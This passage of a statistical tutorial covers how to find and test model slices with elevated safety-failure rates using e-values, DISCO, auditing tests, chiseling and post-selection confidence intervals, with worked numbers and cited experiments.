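A subtler version of the mistake is to define a slice by a feature of the responses. Suppose the model fails on 5% of prompts of every kind. Half of its harmful answers contain a numbered list, compared with 2% of its safe ones. Among prompts that received a numbered list, the failure rate is

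0.05 · 0.5 / (0.05 · 0.5 + 0.95 · 0.02) ≈ 57%.

If the evaluator sent the same prompts again, the model would fail on about 5% of them, because the numbered list is a sign of failure rather than a property of the request.

The evaluator could still collect new responses and test a claim about them, for example that more than 5% of the model's numbered lists are harmful. The result would help someone who builds an output filter. To test a claim about requests, the evaluator has to translate the pattern into a feature of the prompt, such as "asks for step-by-step instructions". Whoever decides which prompts have the feature should not see the responses.

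### Searching on one part and testing on another

The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts into two parts. The evaluator searches the first part freely and writes down a definition, a tolerated rate and a bet for each candidate slice, then tests the candidates on the second part. The e-values are valid because the search did not use the second part, and m is only the number of candidates. With eight candidates and α = 10%, a slice needs an e-value of 80 on its own, and nine failures in 50 prompts are enough to reach it.

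Dividing the suite leaves less data for both the search and the test. If 1% of the requests come from self-declared nurses, the suite has about 100 such requests and each half has about 50. The evaluator can avoid this loss by searching the whole suite and writing new prompts for the test. Either way, the test data can be used only once. An evaluator who narrows "nurses" to "nurses on night shift" after a disappointing result needs another set of prompts.

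The evaluator should also keep clusters together when splitting the data, by assigning all paraphrases of a template to the same half. If a template has five paraphrases and the evaluator assigns each prompt at random, the chance that all five land in the same half is only 1/16. Suppose that paraphrases always fail together, and the search finds ten failed templates that share some trait by accident. Any paraphrases of those templates in the other half fail too, so the test confirms the accidental pattern. Betting once per template doesn't prevent this, because ten failed templates again give 4¹⁰.

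The same applies to repeated responses to one prompt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models' failures on templated problems cluster on a small set of inputs and persist when the researchers resample. If the search uses one response to such a prompt and the test uses another, the second failure adds little new evidence about the slice.

New prompts can also leak information from the original failures. Someone who writes 50 requests from nurses while looking at those failures is likely to produce near-copies. In their experiments, Madras and colleagues use a separate call to a language model to write the prompts. The model receives the general task, the description of the pattern, the number of prompts needed and a list of earlier prompts to avoid, but no responses.

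Some evaluators keep inventing slices and testing each on new prompts, with no planned end. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) covers this case. The evaluator fixes a series of weights that add up to at most 1, and the i-th slice uses weight γᵢ in place of 1/m, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the final number of slices. Later slices need much stronger evidence, however. With γᵢ = 1/(i(i + 1)) and α = 10%, the first slice needs an e-value of 20 on its own, the tenth 1,100 and the hundredth 101,000.

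### How often model-driven searches are wrong

The false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95 that Madras and colleagues found for uncorrected searches are averages over five tasks:

- **Word count:** for which dishes does a model write longer recipes in French than in English?
- **Hedging:** on which topics does a model avoid words such as "perhaps"?
- **Cats:** when does an image model favour a particular coat colour?
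- **Handedness:** when does an image model mostly draw right-handed people?
- **Symmetry:** on which patterns can an image model complete a mirror image?

The symmetry task has the same form as a safety slice, although none of these tasks tests for dangerous behaviour. The searching model looks for kinds of pattern on which accuracy is above or below 90%, so the tolerated failure rate is 10%.

No list of true patterns exists for these models, so the team tried to replicate each reported pattern on 100 new queries. One measure counts a pattern as false if its replication p-value is above 0.05, which can misclassify small but real effects. Their main measure, the Storey estimator, estimates the share of false patterns by doubling the share with a replication p-value above 0.5. It doubles that share because a pattern whose true rate is exactly at the limit is equally likely to have a p-value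 above or below 0.5. When patterns are clearly false, nearly all their p-values are above 0.5 and the estimate is too high, although it can't exceed 100%.

The five search methods range from self-report, which asks the model to describe its own habits, to an "investigator agent" that keeps a research log and uses previous results to plan each batch of queries. The table shows each method's average false discovery rate by type of task, before and after the team added an e-BH step with α = 10%.

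| Search method | Text tasks, uncorrected | Text tasks, with e-BH | Image tasks, uncorrected | Image tasks, with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Even coverage of fixed categories | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Fewer categories, repeated samples | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

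Results varied more on single tasks. On word count, adaptive red-teaming had a false discovery rate of 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the searching model, 0.75 with GPT-4o and 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The investigator agent had the opposite order, doing best with Gemini and worst with Claude. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a search method that does well with one model will do well with another. Several of these models were well behind the best available in late 2026, and newer ones could have quite different rates.

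Some of the false patterns sound plausible. An investigator agent reported that an OpenAI image model was less than 90% accurate on half-hidden Chinese characters, but the model succeeded on 95 of 100 new images. The claim that it struggles with several symbols stacked vertically held up, with only 70 successes in 100.

The e-BH step is a form of data splitting. The team uses half the query budget for the search and the other half for new queries about each reported pattern, then uses e-BH to select which patterns to keep. The team sets m in advance to the largest number of patterns the search may report, and assigns each unused place an e-value of zero. For the same total budget, this reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

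On the image tasks, self-report with e-BH still had an estimated rate of 0.19, above the target of 0.10. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.34, so the excess could be chance. On handedness alone, however, the rate was 0.29, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.42, entirely above the target. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. A vague description can lead to one kind of prompt in the test and another in the replication.

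The replication also uses the same searching model and the same target as the discovery. If the searching model grades a certain kind of response wrongly, it will probably make the same error in the replication, and a false pattern will count as true. The reported rates may therefore be too low for tasks where grading is hard.

### DISCO

Splitting the budget in half is wasteful when some patterns are obvious after 20 queries and others need 100. Madras and colleagues propose an algorithm called DISCO that searches and tests at the same time. It relies on e-processes. An e-process is a running e-value that remains valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop collecting data, so that

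𝔼[E_τ] ≤ 1 under the null hypothesis, for every stopping rule τ.

The stake in a betting game on fresh prompts is an example of an e-process. According to *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026), an evaluator may stop many e-processes at any time and apply e-BH to their current values, provided each is valid given everything the evaluator knows, including results for other slices.

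That condition can fail when slices share templates. Suppose the next prompt in slice A paraphrases one the evaluator has already tried in slice B, and the two always fail together. The evaluator continues with A only if the prompt in B failed. At a true failure rate of 5%, the expected factor is 0.05 · 4 + 0.95 · 1 = 1.15, although A's bets would be fair to someone who had seen only A. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) treats stopped e-processes rigorously, and *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) credits it with raising this problem of shared information.

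Each round of DISCO has four steps:

1. A selector, which can be a language model, proposes a new slice or returns to an earlier one.
2. A separate process writes a batch of new prompts for that slice and collects the responses.
3. A statistical test, chosen before the slice's first batch, turns the results into a p-value and then an e-value.
4. The algorithm multiplies this into the slice's running e-value. It freezes the slice, meaning that no more prompts go to it, once the running value reaches a preset cap or the slice has had a preset number of rounds.

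When the budget runs out, the evaluator applies e-BH with m equal to the number of slices tested. This number is usually well below the maximum the budget allowed, so a smaller e-value is enough to flag a slice.

Counting afterwards is normally a mistake. Suppose an evaluator tests acceptable slices one after another, counts m as they go and stops at the first slice they can report. At α = 10% the first slice needs an e-value of 10. With an aggressive bet, an acceptable slice can reach exactly 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise lose everything. The second slice then needs 20, which it reaches with probability 1/20, and so on. Over at most ten slices, the chance of a false report is

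1 − (1 − 1/10)(1 − 1/20) … (1 − 1/100) ≈ 0.26.

Every e-value here is valid. The problem is that m is small exactly when an acceptable slice has a large e-value. The proof for e-BH bounds the FDP by the sum of αEᵢ/m over acceptable slices, and the expected value of that sum is easy to calculate only if m doesn't depend on the e-values. If the evaluator had fixed m at ten, each slice would have needed an e-value of 100, and the chance of a false alarm would have been just under 10%.

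DISCO removes most of this dependence by limiting the information the selector receives. In the simplest version, the selector receives only whether each slice's running e-value is below the cap or has reached it, not the responses or the exact e-values. If an acceptable slice stays below the cap, its exact e-value therefore can't influence which slices the selector tries next, or how many. Given that the slice stayed below the cap, its e-value is independent of m, so the evaluator can calculate its expected value as if m were fixed.

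Let A be the largest expected e-value of an acceptable slice that has stayed below the cap, over the permitted numbers of rounds. Let P be the probability that an acceptable slice reaches the cap, and K the largest number of slices the budget allows. Madras and colleagues prove that

FDR ≤ αA + KP.

The first term covers runs in which no acceptable slice reaches the cap. The second covers all other runs and assumes that every slice they report is false. In one of the paper's examples, α is 5%, the budget allows 30 slices, each slice gets at most three rounds, the cap is 200 and κ, the calibrator's setting, is 0.5. A is then about 1 and P is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With a cap of 50 and κ = 0.2, P rises to 0.0026 and the bound to about 12%, though a refined calculation lowers it to 6.8%. The evaluator can also run e-BH at a stricter level to keep the whole bound at the target.

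More detailed feedback helps the selector but weakens the guarantee. With three bins instead of two, the selector can tell which slices are close to the cap, and those slices have large e-values by definition. In one three-bin example, A rises to 5.3 and the bound rises to 28%.

The evaluator calculates a second, often tighter bound after the run from the actual number of slices and rounds. The team used this bound in the experiments, with a cap of 50, at most three rounds per slice and α = 10%. It holds unless an acceptable slice reaches the cap, which had a probability of up to about 3% on average. If those cases are counted as complete failures, the overall FDR could be as high as 13%.

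DISCO found an average of 7.1 true patterns per run on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks. A version that fixes m in advance at the largest number the budget allows found 4.4 and 4.1. The estimated false discovery rate was at most 1% in all these cases. On symmetry, the hardest task for these methods, both found about one true pattern per run, so DISCO had almost no advantage.

These averages combine runs with three bins and runs in which the selector saw exact e-values and failure summaries, which the second bound permits with a penalty. On text tasks, the selector limited to three bins found an average of 8.9 true patterns, compared with 5.3 for the one that saw exact values and summaries. On image tasks, the two found about the same number.

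A much simpler rule also did well on these tasks. It reports any slice as soon as the slice's own e-value reaches 1/α, with no correction for the number of slices. Its estimated false discovery rate was about 1%, and it found slightly more true patterns than DISCO on text tasks. But in simulations where real patterns were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the target. Evaluating a well-trained model with few weaknesses is more like those simulations than like a task where most proposed patterns are real.

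### When DISCO's assumptions fail

DISCO needs new prompts in every round. A fixed suite has only 50 in a category, and the same prompt may belong to "forged prescriptions", "requests from nurses" and "requests in French". If the evaluator reuses the response to that prompt for all three slices, the status of one slice reveals something about the others, and the argument for counting m afterwards no longer holds. The evaluator can use a fixed suite for the search but needs additional prompts for the test.

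The second assumption is memoryless sampling, which means that once the prompt is chosen, the response must not depend on earlier prompts, responses or hypotheses. This holds for a fixed model that starts each conversation afresh. It fails if the product remembers earlier conversations or if the developer patches weaknesses during the audit. After a patch, the running e-value mixes evidence about two models, and a large value shows only that at least one of them failed too often. The evaluator should test one fixed version and start again from one dollar after an update.

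DISCO also needs to know how the p-values are distributed when the null hypothesis is true, because the evaluator calculates A and P from that distribution. Madras and colleagues use randomisation to make the p-values uniform for a slice exactly at the tolerated rate. Most acceptable slices in a safety suite fail less often than that, so their p-values tend to be larger. For this case the paper offers a cruder bound,

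FDR ≤ α + K/cap.

With 30 slices and a cap of 50, the second term alone is 60%. To reduce it to 5%, the evaluator would have to raise the cap to 600.

### Two opposed null hypotheses

An auditor with a small budget may want to know only whether the model has a serious weakness anywhere. Zhou and colleagues turn this question into a single null hypothesis, so the number of slices no longer matters. Write r(S) for the true failure rate in slice S. With a tolerated rate of 5%, their "model's null" is

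r(S) ≤ 0.05 for every slice S that contains at least a share ε of all prompts.

In their experiments, ε is 5%. The auditor picks a slice, draws a random prompt from it, bets on a failure and uses the result to choose the next slice. If the null hypothesis for the model is true, every slice the auditor could pick is acceptable, so each bet multiplies the stake by a factor with an expected value of at most 1, however the auditor chose the slice. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis once the stake reaches 1/α, and may stop at any time.

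A small example shows what such a rejection establishes. Suppose the auditor draws two prompts from each of six slices, and four of the slices produce one failure each. With λ = 3.16 the stake is

4⁴ · (0.80/0.95)⁸ ≈ 65.

At α = 5% the auditor needs only 20, so they can conclude that at least one slice fails too often. But the evidence from any single slice is at most 4 · 0.84, or about 3.4, which is too little to name it. Zhou and colleagues note that their test does not require finding the worst slice or estimating its failure rate. To name a slice, the auditor could write 50 new prompts for each of the four suspected slices and apply e-BH with m = 4.

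The failing slice may have no description, because Zhou and colleagues allow any large enough set of prompts, whether or not the prompts have anything in common. Suppose a model always fails on the same 1% of prompts and never on the others. Those prompts and any other 4% form a set with a 20% failure rate, so the model's null hypothesis is false even if the failures are scattered over every topic.

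The auditor also has to draw prompts at random within a slice. If a model always fails on 0.2% of prompts and never elsewhere, no set containing 5% of all prompts can have a failure rate above 4%, so the null is true. But an auditor who could guess which prompts fail and choose them one by one would see only failures. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the auditor picks the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy. This is harmless there because they assigned accuracy by subject and level, but it could cause false alarms on a real suite.

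Zhou and colleagues compare four ways of betting. The simplest uses a fixed λ, and another adjusts λ to the failures seen so far. The other two spread the starting dollar over many possible starting times:

E_t = Σ (from j = 1 to t) wⱼ · E_{j:t},

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and E_{j:t} is the result of betting from prompt j to prompt t. An auditor often spends the first prompts looking in the wrong places. With a single bet, those early passes shrink the whole stake, while here part of the money is still untouched when the auditor finds the weak slice.

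Because passing such a test does not certify a model, Zhou and colleagues add an "auditor's null", which states that the auditor's strategy will find a weakness within a budget of b prompts and stay with it:

for some τ ≤ b, r(S_t) > 0.05 for every t ≥ τ,

where S_t is the slice the auditor picks at step t. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the model has passed the audit. The test bets on passes instead of failures and starts at prompt b. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier is pointless, since before then no valid test can have more power than its error rate. The bets also grow slowly. At a tolerated rate of 5%, even the boldest bet multiplies the stake by only 1/0.95 for each pass, so the auditor needs at least 59 passes in a row to reach 20.

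The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at level α without further correction. But both can be false when the model has a weakness that this auditor can't find. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two become exact opposites only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists.

One test of the method used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated scores. The target accuracy was 85%, and the simulated model did worse in chemistry. An adaptive auditor that predicted accuracy from the text of the questions detected the weakness much more often than one that sampled evenly from all subjects. The best of the four bets combined an adjustable λ with many starting times. An auditor who already knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only 15 to 25 questions. When the auditor sampled evenly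 or used a model trained beforehand, the flawed system often passed, and a reader could easily mistake such a pass for proof of safety.

No method reported a weakness when there was none. This was a fairly easy check, because chemistry accuracy was 92% to 96%, well above the target, and there were only 100 simulations per setting.

The second experiment used real data from a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its accuracy was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, 11 of which were below the target of 83%. The auditor could not see the category labels, yet it sampled the less accurate categories more often (correlation −0.84). The methods ranked in a similar order to the first experiment. All 2,268 scores came from only 81 notes, so errors in different categories may be related because they come from the same difficult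 notes.

Zhou and colleagues warn that when the auditor writes the prompts instead of drawing them from real use, a rejection shows a weakness among the kind of prompts the auditor generates, which may make up less than a fraction ε of real requests. Likewise, a pass applies only to users as the generator simulates them.

### Chiseling a slice out of a fixed suite

An evaluator who can't add to a set of graded prompts could still use data splitting. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) proposes a more efficient alternative. This method reports a single region of the data, defined by input features, whose average outcome is above a chosen cutoff.

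The evaluator starts with the whole suite as the region and looks at the results for a small random sample, say 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts. They fit any model that predicts failure from a prompt's features. Then they remove the prompts with the lowest predicted failure rates from the region, look at the results for those prompts, refit the model and repeat. Every decision uses only results from outside the current region, so the prompts still inside behave like a fresh random sample from that region, and the evaluator can test them with an ordinary binomial test. If 400 prompts remain and 35 of them failed, the p-value for a tolerated rate of 5% is about 0.001.

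Data splitting is a special case of chiseling in which the evaluator fits the model once and never updates it. In chiseling, the evaluator usually keeps updating the model with the prompts removed, so the first fit can use a smaller sample and leave more data for the test.

The evaluator may also test several regions in turn and report the first that passes. The levels αₜ for the separate tests must satisfy

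1 − Π(1 − αₜ) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, an evaluator who tests the first region at 2.5% can test the next at about 2.56%. Repeated tests on overlapping data would ordinarily need a stricter correction, but Cheng and colleagues account for the overlap exactly by calculating each cutoff given that the earlier tests did not reject. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the probability of wrongly reporting an acceptable region is at most α at any sample size, if the data points are independent draws from one distribution.

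Each method's score was the amount by which the region's average exceeded the cutoff, multiplied by the region's share of the population. In simulations with pass-or-fail outcomes, 100 features and a cutoff of 90%, chiseling's best score was 40% to 150% higher than that of the next-best method, which also had to split the data. Chiseling was then applied to 36,501 responses from an American survey experiment, in which support for a spending programme was about 35 percentage points higher when the question said "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". It found a group of about 4% of respondents in which the difference was 50 points.

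For a safety suite, the independence condition means that all paraphrases of a template should leave the region together. The evaluator may read any failed response outside the region but none inside it, so they can't start from an interesting failure and build a region around it, as the evaluator with the nurses did. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the choice of which points to reveal could depend on outcomes as well as inputs.

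Chiseling normally produces one region, whereas DISCO can report many slices. A variant of chiseling reports several regions and controls the FWER, but they all come from the same shrinking sequence. If a model has separate weaknesses in forged prescriptions and gun smuggling, the evaluator may remove one of these topics from the region early because the first 1,000 prompts happened to contain few failures of that kind. They can't put that topic's prompts back, because they have already seen the results.

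## Stating how severe each reported failure is

Under the FDR, a reported slice is correct if its true failure rate is above the tolerated rate by any amount. In the running example, e-BH reports 20 categories with observed failure rates of 18% to 24%. If each category's true rate is 5.1%, the report contains no false alarms, but the observed rates are far too high. A developer deciding what to fix first needs to know how far above 5% each category's true rate is, and observed rates tend to exaggerate this when slices are selected because those rates are high.

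### How far the worst category overstates its failure rate

Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in all 200 categories. The expected number of failures in the worst one is

Σ (from k = 1 to 50) [1 − (1 − P(X ≥ k))^200] ≈ 7.6,

where X is the number of failures in a single category. The worst category therefore shows a rate of about 15% on average, ten points too high.

Real failures are overstated too. If 20 categories have a true failure rate of 15% and the other 180 have 5%, the worst observed result will average about 12.5 failures in 50, or 25%, which is again ten points too high. Categories that don't rank worst can also be overstated. If the evaluator reports only categories with at least nine failures, a category with a true rate of 15% will average 20.7% when it is reported.

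Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the bias is especially large when many candidates compete closely for first place. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when errors follow a normal distribution:

(1 − h²) · σ · κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For 200 categories, κ is about 2.75. If all true rates are 5%, h² is zero and σ is 3.1 points, so the formula gives an overstatement of 8.5 points. The exact overstatement is higher, at ten points, because failure counts are skewed to the right. If the true rates varied as much as the chance errors do, the overstatement would be about six points.

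Top scores on leaderboards have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than that.

The correction repeatedly draws a smaller sample of tasks, ranks the models on it, and measures how far the top model's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The average excess, scaled down to match the full number of tasks, is the estimated bias. The supporting theory assumes that the number of tasks grows while the number of models stays fixed, so it provides little support for using the method on 200 categories with 50 prompts each. The method also gives a corrected score but no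 bound on the true value.

### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

If there is a 90% probability that every slice's interval contains that slice's true failure rate, the interval for whichever slice the evaluator publishes also contains the true rate with at least 90% probability. The simplest way to get such intervals is the Bonferroni correction, which for 200 slices requires a confidence level of 99.95% for each interval. For a slice with 12 failures in 50 trials, the exact interval then runs from 7.5% to 49%, compared with 14.5% to 36% for the ordinary 90% interval.

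Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap instead, which imitates a repeat of the evaluation by drawing prompts from the existing suite with replacement. Slices that overlap or fail together then do so in the imitation too, so the method can account for their dependence. Their basic version has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 prompts from the suite of 10,000, with replacement, and recompute the failure rate of every slice.
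2. For each slice, take the difference between the new rate and the original one. Multiply it by the slice's share of the prompts in the original suite and by its share in the new draw.
3. Record the largest of these weighted differences over all slices.
4. Repeat many times. For 90% confidence, let t be the value that 90% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.

The lower bound for a slice is then

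observed rate − t / share²,

where share is the slice's share of the original suite. The weights are necessary because the rates of very small slices vary so much that the bootstrap cannot reliably estimate the largest unweighted error.

However, these weights make the bounds for small slices almost useless. A domain holds 10% of the suite and a category 0.5%, so the category's margin is 400 times as wide, although its sampling error is only about 4.5 times as large. Cherian and Candès therefore divide each weighted difference by a scale factor

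s = max(share, p*)^1.5 · σ

and change the margin to t · s / share². They recommend using the standard deviation of all results in the suite for σ, because estimating it separately for each slice can make the bounds less reliable. For slices with a share above p*, the margin now shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, as in an ordinary confidence interval. The price is a somewhat looser bound for the largest slices.

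The evaluator chooses the threshold p*. At 1%, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, a category in the running suite is below the threshold, and its margin is 2.8 times as wide as the square-root rule would give. Lowering p* to 0.5% solves this for categories, but a subcategory's margin is still 11 times as wide as the rule would give.

The method can also cover infinitely many slices, such as every range of prompt lengths. The collection of slices must have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which limits how many ways the slices can divide a set of prompts. Intervals and rectangles meet this condition, but the collection of all subsets does not. Another version replaces slices with smooth weights, so a prompt can count partly towards a group.

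Cherian and Candès used 4,000 simulated data points to test a prediction method designed to be right 90% of the time. They computed lower bounds on its accuracy over 1,275 intervals of the input, which ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, accuracy was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2.

Their analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, covered 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, and flagged most of the groups under 25. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a target false discovery rate of 10% rather than simultaneous bounds, so a flag indicates that a group exceeds the five-point limit but not by how much.

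They computed bounds for a different measure, the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended. With 90% confidence, this share was at least 1.87 points higher among African-American defendants than among Caucasian defendants. Their method allows for error in the Caucasian rate, which Tang and colleagues' 2.5-point bound does not. They also computed simultaneous intervals for subgroups, which confirmed rough parity with Caucasian defendants for several African-American subgroups but not all.

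The guarantee requires independent draws and holds only in the limit of large samples. In simulations with a nominal level of 90%, all the bounds held at once in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 or 200 data points, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. Evaluators should be especially careful when failures are rare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that a joint bootstrap could break down on sparse or lopsided pass-or-fail data. For fewer than 100 items, it recommends the Šidák correction, which is almost identical to Bonferroni.

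The bootstrap may not give much narrower intervals than a Bonferroni correction. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), which compares models on a shared benchmark, Bonferroni would have made 210 simultaneous intervals only about 5% wider than those from a method that uses the dependence between them. For a suite of 200 separate categories, exact intervals with a Bonferroni correction are safer. The bootstrap is more useful for large slices that overlap heavily.

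An evaluator who publishes only the worst slice can sometimes get a narrower interval with the zoom correction of Zrnic and Fithian. It gives very wide intervals to slices that are far from being the worst, which uses little of the permitted error and leaves more for the slices that are close to it. If one slice's failure rate is far above all the others, its interval is nearly as narrow as an ordinary uncorrected one. If many slices are close, the interval is about as wide as a simultaneous one. Methods that condition on which slice was worst can produce extremely wide intervals when several slices are close.

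### Intervals for the reported slices only

Simultaneous bounds protect all 200 categories, although the report may contain only 20. A less demanding goal is to limit the false coverage rate (FCR), the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value:

FCR = 𝔼[reported intervals that miss / max(reported intervals, 1)].

The e-BY procedure in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2022) controls the false coverage rate. If the evaluator reports |S| of m slices, each reported slice gets an interval with error level α|S|/m. For 20 of 200 categories and α = 10%, the error level is 1%, so each is a 99% confidence interval.

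The intervals must come from e-values. For each candidate failure rate θ, the evaluator needs an e-value E(θ) that is valid if θ is the true rate. The interval contains every θ with

E(θ) < m/(α|S|).

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes this as playing a separate game against every candidate value. The evaluator excludes a candidate if the bettor makes a lot of money against it.

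For a category with 12 failures in 50, bet on a failure rate of 20% against each candidate:

E(θ) = (0.20/θ)^12 · (0.80/(1 − θ))^38.

At θ = 5% this gives the same e-value as before, about 24,500. In a report of 20 categories, the evaluator excludes every θ with an e-value of at least 100, and the remaining values form the interval. The e-value is 108 at θ = 9.0% and 99 at 9.1%, so the interval starts at 9.1%. For θ above 20%, the same formula is a bet that the true rate is lower than θ. The e-value reaches 100 at θ = 45.2%, which sets the upper end. The evaluator can therefore report an observed rate of 24% with an interval of 9.1% to 45.2%.

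The table gives the intervals for the whole report.

| Failures out of 50 | Observed rate | Interval in a report of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24% | 9.1% to 45.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 6.9% to 40.1% |
| 9 | 18% | 5.7% to 37.8% |

All the intervals lie above 5%. This always happens for an e-BH report if the evaluator uses the same bets for the intervals as for e-BH, because both methods compare the e-value at 5% with the same threshold. The intervals also overlap heavily, so the evaluator shouldn't claim that a category with 12 failures is truly worse than one with nine.

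The proof for e-BH also applies here. An interval for slice i misses the true rate rᵢ only if Eᵢ(rᵢ) ≥ m/(α|S|), which is the condition for a self-consistent report with Eᵢ(rᵢ) in place of Eᵢ. The FCR is therefore at most α for any choice of slices and any dependence between them. The e-values within each slice must still be valid, so a category full of paraphrases needs bets on template means and will have a wider interval.

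Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed an earlier version for ordinary confidence intervals, which needs either stronger assumptions or wider intervals. The narrower intervals require the slices to be independent or positively dependent, and the evaluator has to know how many slices they would have reported if one slice's results had been different. Someone who chose the slices while reading transcripts can't know this. Without these assumptions, the method divides the error level by about 5.9 for 200 categories, which widens the intervals.

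| Method for the category with 12 failures | Confidence level of the interval | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, no correction | 90% | 14.5% to 36.0% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, exact, with assumptions | 99% | 10.6% to 42.5% |
| e-BY, report of 20 | 99% | 9.1% to 45.2% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, exact, any dependence and selection | 99.83% | 8.6% to 46.6% |
| Bonferroni, exact, all 200 categories | 99.95% | 7.5% to 49.1% |
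| e-BY, report of one | 99.95% | 6.5% to 51.4% |

The advantage of e-BY over the cautious Benjamini–Yekutieli interval is small here, and it was also modest when Xu, Wang and Ramdas applied both methods to 263 product experiments at Twitter. At α = 10%, e-BY supported releasing the new version in 127 experiments, compared with 122 for the older method.

When the whole bet is on a single rate of 20%, E(θ) is always 1 at θ = 20%, so the interval contains 20% whatever the results. Even a category with 30 failures in 50 could not have a lower bound above 20%. Spreading the starting dollar evenly over bets on every rate between 0 and 1 removes this restriction. For 12 failures the interval then widens, running from 7.5% to 48.8%, but it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the data.

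The evaluator can get narrower intervals for slices where failure would do more harm by giving those slices larger weights. Each slice's weight wᵢ must be set in advance, the weights can sum to at most m, and the error level for each reported slice becomes wᵢα|S|/m. Suppose 20 weapons categories each get a weight of 4 and the other 180 categories each get a weight of 2/3. If the report includes 20 categories, a weapons category with 12 failures has a lower bound of 10.9%, up from 9.1% without weights, while any other category with 12 failures has a lower bound of 8.7%.

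An FCR of 10% is an average over the reported intervals and over repetitions of the evaluation, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for a slice once it has been reported. Suppose the evaluator reports a slice only when its whole interval is above 5%. If the slice's true failure rate is 4%, every interval reported for it will miss the true rate. Xu, Wang and Ramdas point out that no method can guarantee coverage for each reported slice without restrictions on how the evaluator selects slices.

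### Retesting the worst slices

The evaluator can avoid the bias by writing fresh prompts for the reported categories, as when testing a slice invented during the search. Fifty new prompts for each of 20 categories come to 1,000, a tenth of the original suite. The old results determined which categories to retest but did not affect the new results, so 90% intervals keep the FCR at or below 10% without being widened.

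If the category with 12 failures has a true rate of 15%, the new batch will contain 7.5 failures on average. With eight failures, the new estimate would be 16%, with an exact 90% interval of 8.2% to 27.0%. This interval is about half as wide as the e-BY interval from the original data, mainly because it needs no correction for selection.

The evaluator can also keep the old evidence by multiplying the e-values of the two batches. The batches together contain 20 failures in 100 prompts, and the e-BY interval in a report of 20 categories is 9.9% to 33.7%. Its lower end is higher than with the new prompts alone, but so is its upper end, because the combined data still include the chance results that put the category in the report.

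Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues compared a retest with a statistical correction by splitting each benchmark in half. They ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top-ranked model's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. The correction is useful when new tasks are unavailable, but they still needed the second half to measure the remaining error.

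Retesting doesn't fix the problem if the evaluator publishes only the worst of the new results, because this again selects results that look bad partly by chance. The evaluator should publish all 20, including those for categories that now look acceptable. New prompts and wider intervals don't correct the errors of a judge that wrongly flags safe answers.

### Scores that weight harm as well as frequency

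In a failure rate, a mildly rude reply counts as much as instructions for a weapon. Some benchmarks therefore grade harm on a scale. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, scores each request from 0 for benign to 10 for catastrophic. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 or more lethal or catastrophic harm. The scores describe the intent behind the request, not the response, so a vague answer to a terrible request could get the same score as a detailed plan. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) instead grades responses, with separate seven-point scales for how severe the harm is and how likely it is for a particular user. For example, advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood score if the user has no income.

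The bet also works for severity scores if the evaluator first rescales them to between 0 and 1. Y is then the severity of the response (zero if harmless), and a tolerated average severity replaces the tolerated rate. The betting factor is no longer a ratio of two probabilities, and the exact binomial p-value no longer applies.

If the evaluator accepts failures in 5% of responses and a typical failure has a severity of 0.4, the matching tolerated average is 0.02. The largest permitted λ then rises from 20 to 50. Compare two categories of 50 prompts with λ = 5, fixed in advance:

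| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Ten of severity 0.2, two of severity 0.9 | Six of severity 0.9 |
| Failure rate | 24% | 12% |
| Average severity | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| E-value against a tolerated average of 0.02 | 326 | 240 |
| Lower bound on average severity in a report of 20 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

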